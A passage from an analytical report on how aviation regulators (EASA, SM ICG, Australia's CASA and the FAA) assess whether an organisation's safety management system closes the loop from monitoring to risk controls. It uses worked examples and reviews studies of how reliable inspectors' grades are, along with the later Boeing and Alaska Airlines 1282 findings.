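The evaluator therefore has to connect the sheets. EASA's 2023 edition suggests picking a safety issue or an area of greater risk and following it through every section of the tool. It also offers a sequence of questions: what are the organisation's main risks, how does it know about them, how does it mitigate them, and how does it know that the mitigation works?

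At the regional airline, the evaluator could pick one report of a near miss with a belt loader and trace it from its log entry to the hazard the analyst linked it to, the investigation and the latest risk assessment. The evaluator would then ask for the decision that followed, the revised procedure with its date, the results of checks made since and, finally, the committee's minutes. This might take an hour or two, and the evaluator would learn more about the loop from it than from the six grades of "effective".

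The evaluator should pick several cases, because a single trail, whether complete or broken, does not prove whether the whole loop works. A complete trail is even weaker evidence if the airline chose it. The cases should include some in which monitoring had already exposed a weak control, since a purely random sample could consist mostly of reports that rightly led to no change.

The trail may also be incomplete on the day of the visit because a new control needs time to show results. SM ICG notes that some authorities do not consider an evaluation finished until the organisation has made its improvements. When an organisation corrects a non-compliance, the authority should independently verify that the correction works.

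### What EASA's 2023 edition adds

The 2023 edition of MSAT uses the same four grades but arranges its sheets differently. Each sheet opens with the relevant text, usually from Annex 19. The assessor writes notes under the four descriptions instead of ticking a box for every numbered indicator. Below the prompts, EASA lists the European rules that apply to each type of organisation, so an inspector who wants to issue a finding can look up the relevant one.

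In the SM ICG tool, feeding information from safety assurance back into SRM is only a prompt. EASA makes it part of the description of "operating", which is its most important change to the loop. That description also includes measuring whether controls work, in a way that supports decisions. To be "effective", an organisation must also investigate why a control failed, which should help it tell whether staff skipped the control or the control doesn't work.

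This makes a finding against the regional airline more likely. Its safety committee sees the graph every month but has never reopened the risk assessment for belt loaders, so an inspector could reasonably conclude that the information does not reach SRM. The airline might reply that the committee is part of SRM. The inspector would then need to show that the committee received the information but did not use it.

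EASA also has a separate set of sheets for compliance monitoring, which checks whether the organisation follows the regulations. European rules combine this function with the SMS in a single management system. The SM ICG tool covers internal audits, but EASA goes into more detail about who monitors compliance, how independent they are, what their programme covers and what happens to the results. An effective organisation passes the systemic causes of audit findings to the people who identify hazards and assess risks, and considers those causes when it reviews its policies and procedures. An audit finding can then lead to a changed risk control as well as a local correction.

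EASA also adds an annex on scalability, which means adapting the management system to the organisation. EASA insists that every element applies to every organisation, however small, but organisations may carry it out differently. It asks assessors to consider the organisation's size, the complexity of its risks, and its circumstances, such as commercial pressure and safety culture.

The annex also covers small organisations, which may have too few incidents to show a trend. If a two-aircraft airline has one near miss with a belt loader in a year and none in the next, the improvement may be chance. EASA accepts that expert judgement may be enough to assess safety barriers when data are scarce, and suggests that small organisations use pooled data and risk profiles of their sector. Many of its grade descriptions refer to "qualitative and quantitative means" where SM ICG refers to SPIs. Relying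 on expert judgement is sensible in these cases, but the evidence is weaker if the expert who judges a control also designed it.

EASA describes MSAT as a flexible aid and warns authorities not to use it as a checklist. An assessor who checks every line could push a small organisation into building an overcomplicated system and could still overlook a major risk.

### How the grades affect the oversight cycle

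EU rules set the intervals and conditions for the longer oversight cycle that good MSAT grades can support. Lexaris, a website that carries the text of aviation rules, reproduces ARO.GEN.305(c), which applies to authorities that oversee air operators. The normal oversight cycle is no longer than 24 months. An authority may shorten it if an organisation's safety performance declines, or extend it to as much as 36 months if the previous 24 months meet four conditions:

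- The organisation has identified hazards and managed the associated risks effectively.
- It has shown continuously that it has full control over all changes.
- The authority has issued no level 1 findings, the most serious kind.
- The organisation has completed all corrective actions within the time that the authority allowed.

The regional airline would probably meet the last three. It makes few changes and handles them well, it has no serious findings, and it corrects audit findings on time. The extension therefore depends on whether the authority grades its hazard identification and risk mitigation as effective. If the authority grades generously, the belt loader problem could go another year without a full review.

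The UK inherited these rules from the EU, and two of its versions allow a longer interval. UK CAA's *145.B.305 Oversight programme* allows a cycle of up to 48 months for maintenance organisations that meet the four conditions and have an approved system for continuously reporting their safety performance and compliance to the authority. UK CAA's *CAMO.B.305 Oversight programme* sets the same limit for organisations that manage the airworthiness of aircraft.

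For a cycle longer than 24 months, the UK CAA's *AMC1 CAMO.B.305(d) Oversight programme* advises at least one focused inspection in every 12-month segment. Such an inspection covers a specific area, so it would catch the belt loader problem only if the inspector chose ground handling or report handling.

Cycles of 24 and 36 months also apply to organisations that design certain light aircraft, under EASA's *21L.B.181 Initial oversight investigation*. The oversight programme can combine management system assessments with product audits, samples of the organisation's work and unannounced inspections. This mix helps inspectors check a loop, because an inspector who finds a design error in a product audit can ask whether the organisation's own monitoring had already detected it.

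### Assessing a design organisation for the first time

EASA has also turned MSAT into a form for assessing design organisations, the companies that design aircraft and parts. The form has 32 questions under 13 topics. For each topic, the assessor records the discussion, lists the evidence and ticks one of the four grades. The form also states the maturity EASA expects when it first approves an organisation or accepts a major change to introduce an SMS.

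The assessor asks several questions about the loop. One is how investigations of errors and near misses lead to improvements in the design management system, and another is how the organisation would process feedback from safety monitoring. Theוּsecond question is hypothetical, and at first approval the organisation may have no real example to give. For safety performance, it only needed a means of combining information from different sources, and the guidance adds "No sample case required".

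EASA was stricter about some other topics. It expected an initial list of hazards, the results of risk analysis for each, and an example of how the organisation had managed a change, which could be the introduction of the SMS itself. A design organisation could therefore pass by showing that it could analyse risks and manage a change, even if it had never changed a control in response to monitoring.

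That was reasonable for a new SMS, which has no history to show. The form's guidance was also temporary, expiring on 7 March 2025, and EASA let assessors apply a higher standard to any organisation that was ready for it. Still, an approval granted on these terms is evidence only that the organisation had the parts of a loop, whether or not it had used them.

EASA's *21.B.430 Initial certification procedure* also allows an organisation to finish certain actions after approval if the delay does not prevent it from working properly and it has an acceptable plan with deadlines. The organisation only has to acknowledge recommendations. Anyone who relies on an early approval should therefore find out which actions were still open and whether the organisation completed them.

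### National versions

Authorities can adapt the tools to their own rules. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) first issued its Form 1591 in 2015. The third version, *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool and Guidance* (2024), adopts the SM ICG tool almost unchanged, including the prompt to look for changed controls, but restores the order of Annex 19. Verification of controls is therefore numbered 3.1.2 in CASA's tool and 2.1.2 in the SM ICG tool, which could confuse anyone who compares evaluations by number.

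CASA made a few substantive changes. The indicator on risk criteria now includes criteria for judging whether a control is effective, which would make it harder for the regional airline's committee to accept the belt loader risk without giving reasons. Another change may help the airline. SM ICG recommends a finding when a process is not operating, while CASA refers to a component or element, which is a larger unit. Risk assessment and mitigation is one element with four indicators, so if the airline failed only on 1.2.3 (2.2.3 in the Australian form), an evaluator could decide that the element as a whole was still operating and issue no finding.

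## How the FAA inspects the loop

The FAA belongs to SM ICG, but its inspectors record their work in the agency's own data collection tools (DCTs), which are sets of questions that an inspector answers and files when examining an organisation. Two branches use DCTs. As of September 2025, the Aircraft Certification Service oversaw companies that design and build aircraft and parts, and Flight Standards oversaw airlines, charter companies and other operators.

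Both branches apply Part 5 but begin differently. A manufacturer has to show the FAA a documented SMS before showing it in use. An existing charter company designs its SMS, starts using it and declares compliance, and inspectors then judge how the system performs.

### Two rounds of questions for manufacturers

FAA staff first verify that a manufacturer's SMS contains the necessary processes, and later evaluate whether the company has used them. The safety assurance questions for the two rounds are in the *AIR Verification Data Collection Tool (DCT)* (2024) and the *AIR Evaluation Data Collection Tool (DCT)* (2024). "AIR" is the FAA's abbreviation for its Aircraft Certification Service. Both sets of questions follow the same steps of the loop, but the verification questions cover what the SMS requires and the evaluation questions cover what the company has done.

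| Step in the loop | Verification | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Has the company documented how it will gather data from eight kinds of source? | Has it gathered data from them? |
| Analysis | Has it documented how it will analyse the data? | Has it analysed the data? |
| Assessing performance | Does its SMS require assessments against its safety objectives? | Has it carried out the assessments? |
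| Ineffective controls and new hazards | Does its SMS require it to use SRM? | Has it applied SRM? |
| Poor safety performance | Has it documented how it will correct deficiencies? | Has it corrected them? |

The evaluation DCT has seven questions. The two missing from the table cover whether the company keeps its safety assurance processes up to date and, for some manufacturers, whether it sends the FAA its six-monthly summary of employee reports. Because some questions have several parts, the evaluator gives up to 18 yes-or-no answers. Only two of these answers, on questions 5 and 6, concern what the company did about a weakness.

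Suppose a company builds light aircraft. A worker tightens the clamp on each fuel line, and a factory inspector checks it with a torque wrench. This check is a risk control. To answer question 5, the evaluator would look for an assessment in which the company judged a control like this ineffective, and for the SRM records that followed. Question 6 covers deficiencies in safety performance, which might include factory inspectors skipping the check.

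A "yes" to question 5 is evidence that the company reopened the risk analysis. The company may have accepted the risk and left the clamp check unchanged, so the evaluator has to read the SRM records to learn whether the control changed. The answer also depends on question 4, which includes whether the company has looked for ineffective controls, because a company that never recognises a bad control has nothing to send back to SRM.

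The number of cases an evaluator examines also matters. In its DCT on training, the FAA tells evaluators to review a sample of employees' records. It gives no such instruction for safety assurance, so an evaluator could answer "yes" after examining one well-handled control and none of the other three.

Evaluators can cross-check some answers against the FAA DCT on safety policy, which includes a question on whether the accountable executive has regularly reviewed safety performance and directed action on poor results. The FAA recommends answering it together with questions 4 and 6. For example, if minutes show that the executive ordered more supervision of the clamp checks, they prove only that the order was given, so the evaluator can also look for the new supervisor's records.

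### Desktop simulation

A company with a new SMS may not yet have found an ineffective control. The FAA therefore allows a desktop simulation, in which the company demonstrates how its SMS would do something it has not yet needed to do. Evaluators may accept a simulation for the five questions in the table, which together cover the whole loop.

At the aircraft company, the evaluator might ask the safety manager to imagine that three customers have reported leaks from correctly tightened clamps. The manager would show where staff would log the reports, who would decide whether the check was ineffective, and which procedure would trigger SRM. If the procedure requires SRM when a check is found ineffective, the evaluator can answer "yes" to question 5.

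The FAA asks evaluators to use the simulation to confirm that the SMS requires the step. Evaluators have already established this in the verification round, so a simulated "yes" adds little evidence about the system's design and none about its use. The simulation can still be worthwhile because it may reveal that two managers each expected the other to make the decision, which nobody would learn from the manual.

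But the exercise leaves out the hardest parts of the job. The evaluator tells the manager that the clamps were correctly tightened and leaked anyway. In a real case, someone has to notice that three reports from different customers are related, resist assuming that a worker made a mistake, and persuade colleagues to pay for a redesign. On SM ICG's scale, a simulated answer could help support a rating of "present" or "suitable" but not "operating", because the process has produced no output.

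Allowing simulations is reasonable at this stage. If the FAA required real cases, it would have to delay evaluating companies whose controls happened to work, and some of those companies might look for a trivial failure to process. The drawback is that the form has no separate answer for a simulation, so the evaluator ticks "yes" either way and cites policies, procedures or other information in a comments column.

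Anyone relying on the completed form therefore needs to read that column. A dated assessment and the SRM record that followed are evidence that the procedure was used, but a procedure number alone suggests that the answer came from a simulation or a document review. An evaluator could make this clear by writing "simulated" beside the answer and listing the records to request at the next audit.

### Activity reviews, compliance audits and maturity assessments

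After the evaluation, a manufacturer moves to continuing oversight under FAA Order 8120.25 (September 2025). FAA staff carry out three activities under the order and record each in its own DCT.

The FAA conducts an activity review during contact it would have with a company anyway, such as a meeting about a failed part or a planned factory. Staff examine how the company managed safety in that matter and give feedback during the review. Using existing contacts avoids extra administrative work. It also lets the FAA cover companies that have no SMS and aren't required to have one, although its feedback to them is only guidance. Staff can skip the review if they decide that safety management isn't relevant to the contact.

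Compliance audits check whether the company follows Part 5, and inspectors combine them with audits they already perform. When the company's principal inspector audits one manufacturing area, the SMS part covers risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion in that area. In a broader quality system audit, it covers all of Part 5, typically across design, production and the safety of products in service. Only companies with a production approval receive these audits. A company that designs an aircraft and licenses another firm to build it receives activity reviews and maturity assessments, but no SMS compliance audit.

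Each year, the principal inspector for a company with a production approval assesses the maturity of its SMS, grading the four components using the available activity reviews and audits. The grades are therefore only as good as the evidence colleagues happened to collect. If all of the year's reviews covered one aircraft model, the inspector knows little about the others.

Rating whole components can also hide a weakness in how they work together. A company could earn a good rating for safety assurance by gathering and analysing data well, and a good rating for SRM by designing controls well for new products, yet seldom refer the ineffective controls it finds to SRM. That weakness belongs to both components and may not lower either rating much, so the inspector would have to describe it in the written feedback.

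FAA staff weigh a company's rated maturity when they decide how much work to delegate to it and how closely to watch it. When they choose how to respond to a non-compliance, they may also consider how the company has acted under its SMS.

When both branches oversee a single SMS, each inspects its own side of the company. Certification staff must tell Flight Standards if a shared policy, procedure or process fails to meet Part 5, but need not report a failure confined to one place. The branches also meet every year to review the company's performance, which gives them a chance to notice that two apparently local failures have the same cause.

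### Following a failure and an employee report

Two of the order's worked examples of activity reviews come close to tracing a case through the whole loop. One begins with a failure that the manufacturer has reported to the FAA, such as a fuel line leaking in flight on one of its light aircraft. An FAA engineer meets the company to investigate.

The engineer first asks how the company learned about the failure, to check its monitoring. If the company heard from the aircraft's owner, the engineer might also ask whether repair shops had seen similar leaks and whether their reports reached anyone at the factory.

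The engineer then asks whether the failure revealed a new hazard, an ineffective control or a deficiency in safety performance. The company has to commit to a diagnosis, which the engineer can test against the evidence. For example, factory records might show that the worker tightened the clamp correctly and the inspector checked it, while an examination might show that engine vibration loosened it later. The company should then conclude that its check is ineffective, because a clamp that is tight when it is manufactured can still loosen in service.

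If the company found an ineffective control or a new hazard, the engineer next asks what SRM produced. The company might show that it analysed the risk of fire, judged the risk unacceptable and chose a clamp with a locking tab. The engineer may also ask whether the company notified others who could address the hazard, such as the clamp supplier and the operators of aircraft already in service. If the company had instead found a performance deficiency, such as an inspector signing without checking, the engineer would ask what corrective action it had taken.

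A company that logged the leak, replaced one clamp and closed the case could not answer the question about SRM. One that blamed the worker would have an answer, but the torque readings would contradict it.

The example ends with the company's response, and the engineer doesn't ask whether the new clamp prevented leaks. It may be too early to know on the day of the meeting. In the order's example about a new factory, FAA staff may return as the changes take effect and ask what monitoring has revealed. The engineer could arrange the same follow-up for the clamp, because the FAA presents all its examples as guidance and expects staff to use their discretion.

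The other example starts with the six-monthly summary of confidential employee reports. For each report the principal inspector picks, the questions are the same as in the failure investigation, from the diagnosis onwards.

The FAA can examine the loop before anything fails in flight by starting from an employee's report. For example, a factory inspector might report that a bracket blocks the torque wrench on one clamp, so colleagues estimate its tightness by hand. If the company closed the report by reminding employees to follow the procedure, the FAA's principal inspector can ask how anyone could follow it with the bracket in the way.

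The FAA inspector chooses which reports to examine, so the company cannot simply present its best case. But the company writes the summary, and the inspector may overlook a line such as "tool access, resolved". An inspector would do well to include reports that the company closed without changing anything and reports that resemble one another. Only companies that hold both the design and production approvals for the same product must submit a summary. Other manufacturers covered by Part 5 must give the FAA access to their SMS information on request.

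### Airlines and other operators

Flight Standards now evaluates an existing operator's new SMS during routine surveillance instead of starting with paperwork. Under the FAA's *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (2026), a charter company submits a declaration of compliance, a signed legal document stating that it has developed and implemented an SMS that meets Part 5. The FAA acknowledges the declaration without approving or accepting the SMS. The company does not have to send its SMS manual, and if it sends the manual anyway, the inspector does not have to evaluate the design at that stage.

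The approach came from the FAA's experience with airlines. According to AIN, Suzette Rash, manager of the agency's Office of Safety Standards, told operators in April 2026 that the earlier airline programme had concentrated on implementation plans. The FAA now wants operators to design an SMS that suits them, use it for a while and fix its faults before they submit their declaration. For new applicants, the FAA still evaluates both the design and the performance of the SMS before it issues an airline or charter certificate.

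Judging performance first avoids long arguments about manuals, and it suits a loop that is valuable for what it changes. But it leaves a period when the only assurance about the SMS comes from the operator. The FAA's *Interim Guidance Based on the Amendments to Title 14* (2025), which expired in May 2026, limited that period for air tour operators by requiring inspectors to examine all four SMS components within 24 months of a declaration. An operator could therefore have run a badly designed loop for up to two years before the FAA had examined every component.

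### The questions introduced in July 2025

FAA inspectors who oversee operators file their DCTs in the Safety Assurance System, which is the FAA's own oversight software and not part of any company's SMS. In July 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that it had replaced two groups of questions in the DCTs on performance with direct questions about safety assurance and SRM. The new questions apply to every operator with an SMS.

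The old groups of questions were called "controls" and "process measurement". The FAA handbook defines controls as the checks and restraints within a process that keep risk acceptable, and process measurement as the way to monitor the process and spot problems. The FAA designed these questions to capture the principles of safety management before most operators had an SMS, and it considered them redundant once the direct questions existed.

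For each area of work under inspection, the inspector now chooses the answer that best describes how the operator applied safety assurance, meaning its monitoring, its assessment of performance and its continuous improvement. A parallel question covers how the operator analysed the system, identified hazards, assessed risks and evaluated controls through SRM. Both have the same six possible answers:

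- The processes were effective.
- They were ineffective in one or more isolated instances.
- They were ineffective in several instances.
- There were systemic or significant issues, or the operator broke a regulation.
- The inspector could not observe the processes.
- The processes were not required.

Inspectors now examine the loop where the work happens, which is the main gain. If the FAA oversaw the regional airline from the previous section, whose belt loaders kept hitting aircraft while its audits and training ran smoothly, an inspector examining baggage loading would answer both questions for that work alone. The airline monitored the collisions but never improved the control or returned the matter to SRM. Its good handling of training certificates would not affect either answer.

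The inspector would still find it hard to choose an answer. One failed control might be an isolated instance, but three years of rising collisions look more like several, and the notice does not specify how many instances count as several. Failing to apply SRM to a control known to be ineffective may also breach § 5.73(b), which would justify the fourth answer. One missed record and a loop that never works could both qualify for that answer, though they differ greatly in severity.

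Each answer also covers several steps. The airline's monitoring was good but its improvement step was missing, and the inspector can give only one answer for safety assurance as a whole. Unless the inspector names the failed step in a comment, a colleague who later reads the file will know that something failed but not which step.

"Not observable" is a useful addition because it lets an inspector record that there is no evidence an operator has ever dealt with an ineffective control. An evaluator of a manufacturer, by contrast, may tick "yes" based on a simulation. Inspectors might choose "not observable" whenever evidence is hard to find, so an area that receives this answer year after year needs a longer visit.

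### The records inspectors may request

The FAA's *Aviation Organizations Performance of SMS* lists records that inspectors may ask to see, with separate columns for safety assurance and SRM. To check whether the loop closed, an inspector can put the records from both columns in the order of events, as in the table below. The table's last column shows what remains in doubt after the inspector has seen each record.

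| What the inspector wants to know | Records on the FAA list | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company find a weak control? | Audit findings on controls; documentation of any control it judged ineffective | Other weak controls may have escaped notice |
| Did the matter return to SRM? | Records that the company conducted SRM and determined the level of risk | Something else may have prompted the SRM |
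| What did managers decide? | The controls they defined, or a signed form accepting the risk | Staff may not have adopted the new control |
| Did the work change? | New procedures, equipment upgrades, training or revised policies | The change may not have reduced the risk |
| Does the changed control work? | Later records of its effectiveness; trend charts | Another cause may explain the improvement |

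No single record on the list connects a particular weakness to the change that addressed it, so the inspector has to make that connection by comparing dates and subjects, or by finding minutes in which managers discussed both. A company can make this easier by giving the report, the risk assessment and the revised procedure the same reference number.

Small companies may have none of the more elaborate records. An undated FAA sheet of examples for inspectors lists basic spreadsheets, meeting notes and emails about corrective action as evidence of safety assurance in a small organisation. An email from an owner telling mechanics to use a new clamp, sent two days after a leak, may link the problem to the fix more clearly than a large airline's dashboard. Inspectors should also talk to employees, who should be able to explain how they would report a hazard.

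According to the FAA's *Voluntary Submission of Data* (2025), a certificate holder that withholds a required record risks suspension of its certificate, and inspectors may not sign a non-disclosure agreement to see such records. US law generally protects SMS data given to the agency from public release, but the FAA can still use the data for enforcement. This protection encourages companies to share candid records, but it also means outsiders usually cannot check whether an inspector read them correctly.

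### What a maturity level is for

Flight Standards inspectors also rate operators on the scale from M1 to M4. The FAA's *Understanding the Relationship Between Safety Culture & SMS Maturity* (2026) advises them to look beyond a company's manuals and combine what they observe of its culture, processes and decisions. Inspectors can learn about the assurance loop by checking whether the company or an outsider finds the problems.

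Much of this evidence comes from conversation. At the April 2026 meeting, Rash and the FAA inspector Jim McKenna acted out a discussion in which a principal inspector and a company's safety officer found a link between maintenance problems. AIN reported that Rash told operators not to fear enforcement action from such talks. She also admitted that judging maturity was a "squishy area" for inspectors, many of them former pilots and mechanics who prefer clear rules. The FAA is training them in the approach, and operators can take disagreements to a higher level.

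Inspectors record the level in the FAA's software, and the agency uses that level to allocate its resources. If an operator has shown that it finds and manages its risks, inspectors can spend more time on others. A rating that is too generous therefore leaves an operator with less attention than it needs.

The handbook also states that the level "is not intended to support or determine approval decisions" on requests to expand operations. One argument for this limit is that Part 5 does not require an operator to reach M3 or M4, so refusing a new route or aircraft type because of an M2 rating would impose a standard that is not in the rule. Another is that the rating depends partly on inspectors' impressions of culture, which may differ. Operators would also be less candid if the rating could block their growth, just as they would be if inspectors issued findings for poor results.

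One objection is that a weak loop does most harm when an operator is growing, since an operator that cannot correct its existing controls will probably struggle with twice as many aircraft. The FAA can address this without using the rating. The handbook advises principal inspectors that they may want to review the operator's SRM when the operator changes its configuration and SRM is required, and it says that SMS data can support requests for approval. An inspector can therefore examine how the operator assessed the risks of expanding, which is more relevant evidence than a general rating and easier for the operator to dispute.

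### How these methods compare with a periodic evaluation

An evaluator using the SM ICG tool grades every part of the SMS against written descriptions. FAA staff more often start from an event or one area of work. Each approach is good at finding failures that the other can miss.

| Method | What it detects best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FAA activity review | A real problem that the company misdiagnosed or never sent to SRM | Weaknesses that have caused no event the FAA knows about |
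| FAA compliance audit | A required process that is missing or unused | Poor results from a process that meets the rule |
| FAA questions on safety assurance and SRM | A loop that fails in one area of an operator's work | Which step of the loop failed |
| Indicator-by-indicator evaluation | Gaps anywhere in the SMS, including parts that have had no recent test | Broken links between separately graded items, and problems that arise between evaluations |

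The regional airline with the belt loaders received six "effective" grades and no finding under a generous indicator-by-indicator evaluation, but it would do worse under an activity review. An inspector who started with one collision would soon ask what safety risk management (SRM) had produced, and the airline would have nothing to show. The FAA uses activity reviews only for manufacturers, but an inspector of operators could ask the same questions during routine surveillance.

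If an airline's employees stop reporting events because a manager punished someone for doing so, few events reach the safety department. An inspector who follows individual cases then has little to examine, and those cases may look well handled. An evaluator working through the indicators has to grade the reporting system itself, and interviews with staff would probably reveal why there are so few reports.

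The approaches also differ in timing. An activity review can happen whenever the FAA meets the company, so staff may examine a failure while people still remember it. A full evaluation might come two or three years later, but by then the company should have data on whether its new control worked. An inspector at an early meeting often can't tell yet, so somebody must remember to check later.

An authority can combine tracing events with evaluating indicators. SM ICG's *SMS Evaluation Tool* (2019), the guide to the 47 indicators, advises evaluators to give credit for what other surveillance has revealed about an SMS. An evaluator could use the trail from a leaking clamp or a belt loader collision as evidence for the indicator on verifying risk controls, and spend the time saved on parts of the system that no recent event has tested.

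## How far the grades can be trusted

A careful evaluation can still produce a misleading grade. Two inspectors may grade the same airline differently, or they may agree on a grade that reflects the airline's manuals more than its work. Even if the grades reflect the work accurately, highly graded airlines may have as many accidents as the others. Researchers have studied each of these problems, but mostly with small samples and with tools other than the regulators' own, and their results don't justify treating a grade as a measurement.

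### Whether inspectors agree with each other

No published study appears to have measured how often inspectors agree when they independently grade the same SMS on the four-grade scale. This is a serious gap because consistency was one of SM ICG's main reasons for building its tool.

The regional airline with the belt loaders shows what such a study would measure. The careful evaluator and the generous one gave the same grade on five of the ten indicators, or 50 per cent, but some of that agreement may be chance. The careful evaluator gave seven "operating" grades and two "effective" ones, while the generous evaluator gave four and six. If each had assigned those grades at random, they would have matched on about (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.40, or 40 per cent, of the indicators. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for chance matches. It is 0 when agreement is no better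 than chance and 1 when it is perfect, and here it is (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.17. These two evaluators are invented, and nobody knows whether real ones would agree more.

The nearest evidence is a study of how FAA inspectors record concerns about safety culture, the shared values and behaviour that put safety ahead of competing goals. In *Safety Culture Assessment by FAA Aviation Safety Inspectors* (Worthington, Gay and colleagues, 2023), 33 inspectors each read three written accounts of inspections, based on real events. In the most worrying account, the inspector could trace a known problem to an accountable executive who had withheld resources and told staff to work around it. In the mildest, someone made a single mistake and corrected it on the spot. The inspectors then answered DCT questions and chose explanations for any unfavourable answer, either from the FAA's existing list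 or from a revised one with more options on culture.

For the most worrying account, inspectors chose an average of 3.27 explanations from the revised list and 2.07 from the existing one, but which list they used made no significant difference for the other accounts. What an inspector records therefore depends partly on the options on the form.

The researchers were testing the new list and did not calculate how closely the inspectors agreed, but the inspectors' answers seem to have varied a good deal. The standard deviation for the revised list was 2.33, which is large relative to the average of 3.27, although some of that spread probably came from differences between questions. Some inspectors answered mostly "not observable" because they found the accounts ambiguous, though on a real visit they could have asked for more information.

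Worthington and colleagues reported agreement figures for a different task. Two senior inspectors and a human factors researcher matched the revised explanations to 43 attributes of a good safety culture, from a model published by the International Atomic Energy Agency. When they worked alone, at least two of the three agreed on a match for 22 attributes, or 51 per cent. After discussion, the figure rose to 38, or 88 per cent. Matching phrases is easier than grading a company, and the figures are not corrected for chance agreement. All three also concluded that the remaining five attributes would be too difficult to assess during routine surveillance. These included learning from experience, which is the purpose of an assurance loop.

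Other parts of aviation take this problem more seriously. Under the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program, airlines train crews to defined standards of proficiency and collect data on the results. Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues argue in *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability* that such a programme needs a way to show that its data are reliable, and examined how consistently instructors judge flight crews. Authorities could run the same kind of check on inspectors who judge an SMS.

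### Whether the grade describes what the organisation does

Inspectors' formal records may leave out concerns they hold, which could mislead anyone who relies on those records. Worthington and colleagues searched FAA inspection records from 2018 to 2021 and found that no inspector had chosen the only available explanation about culture, "lack of safety culture". Yet the 33 inspectors who volunteered for their field test had concerns about the culture at an average of 44.3 per cent of the operators they oversaw. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers may not represent all inspectors and the records excluded the most common type of inspection. The wording may also have put inspectors off, since few companies have no safety culture at all.

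A grade may also depend on whom the evaluator asks. Karanikas, Roelen and colleagues (2019), in *Institutionalisation, Capability and Effectiveness of Aviation Safety Management Systems*, tried out a self-assessment questionnaire at 18 aviation companies. Safety departments scored how fully the company had designed and implemented its SMS. Managers scored their own ability to run it, including whether they had the skills, equipment and information. Front-line employees scored what the SMS delivered to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.81 from safety departments, 0.72 from managers and 0.75 from employees.

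The three sets of scores had no statistically significant correlation. At one company, the safety department's answers came to 0.88, the managers' to 0.54 and the employees' to 0.61. An evaluator who spoke only to the safety department would have formed a much better impression of the company than one who spoke to the managers.

Karanikas and colleagues concluded that the three questionnaires measure different things, which is plausible because the groups answered different questions. The sample was also too small to detect anything but a strong correlation, and at some companies only one or two employees took part. Questionnaire length may matter too, since one company's safety department scored 0.59 on the 149-question version and 0.83 on the 48-question version.

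Managers may also run their operations with little reference to the SMS. Stroeve, Smeltink and Kirwan (2022), in *Assessing and Advancing Safety Management in Aviation*, describe interviews with 48 middle managers at European airlines, airports, manufacturers and air traffic services. These managers typically relied more on their own judgement and that of key staff than on formal safety indicators to assess how safe their operations were. An evaluator could find the indicators well designed and up to date without learning that managers seldom use them. The paper also presents SMART, the five-level maturity scale that Pierobon recommends, but contains no results from its use in organisations.

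The most direct challenge to maturity ratings comes from a study of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) reports a 2013 survey that 31 of the squadron's 76 members answered. For each of 28 items, respondents chose which of five descriptions best fitted their workplace, without knowing which maturity level each one represented. A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing.

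A committee that did not include the researchers investigated the accident, and the researchers then matched its findings to the survey items. The squadron had been rated very mature in the survey for how it balanced safety against the mission and how it handled rule-breaking, but the committee identified both as causes of the accident. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues add that in 2009 Antonsen found a similar mismatch between a survey and the investigation of a major oil and gas incident.

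The Dutch paper's title overstates the evidence, because one squadron and one accident cannot establish that high ratings predict bad outcomes. Investigators look for weaknesses after an accident and will usually find some, even in an organisation that is better than most. The survey covered culture and not a whole SMS, and fewer than half the squadron answered it. But the case does show that people can sincerely describe their workplace as mature in the same respects in which it is about to fail. Interviews alone are therefore weak support for an "effective" grade.

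### What later reviews found at Boeing and Southwest

Nobody appears to have checked a large set of regulators' grades against independent observation. The best substitute is to compare cases in which a regulator accepted an organisation's arrangements with later reviews by someone else.

Boeing had an SMS before Part 5 covered manufacturers, and the FAA accepted it under a voluntary programme. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a 2015 settlement required the company to adopt more rigorous safety standards, but the resulting plan was only two years old and still under development when Boeing built the aircraft that later lost a door plug. The FAA's acceptance was not a grade of "effective", so the case tests only the value of a regulator's acceptance, not the accuracy of the four grades.

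In 2020, Congress ordered an expert review of companies that do some certification work on the FAA's behalf, which in practice meant Boeing. The FAA chose the panel's members, but the panel reached its own conclusions. It worked from March 2023 to February 2024, reviewing seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and holding over 250 interviews at six company locations, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

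The panel found that Boeing's SMS procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks, so an evaluator working from documents could have graded much of the system as present. But the procedures and training were complex and kept changing, and employees were confused about their part in the SMS. People at all levels were unaware of the company's safety metrics. Some interviewees doubted that the reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. On SM ICG's definitions, these findings cast doubt on whether parts of the SMS were suitable or operating, and would make a grade of "effective" very hard to defend.

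The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), so it did not dispute the panel's findings about a system it had accepted.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, started from a single event, the loss of the door plug from an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024. It examined how Boeing's factory recorded the removal of parts and how the FAA oversaw the factory. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* reports that in the two years before the accident Boeing's SMS was inadequate and did not proactively identify and reduce risks. The FAA had accepted the system but had no formal arrangement for checking how it performed.

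In *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*, the NTSB lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause. The NTSB found, in effect, that the assurance loop had not closed, because the FAA had failed to make sure that Boeing dealt with repeated and systemic failures to follow the parts removal process. The NTSB recommended that Boeing revise its SRM process to identify the root causes of such failures and evaluate whether corrective actions work.

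Investigators who know that an accident has happened may judge the system behind it more harshly. The expert panel's work is a useful check on that bias because the panel had been working for ten months when the door plug came off, and Congress had not asked it to investigate any accident. However, the panel acknowledged that quality problems that became public during its work had amplified its concerns.

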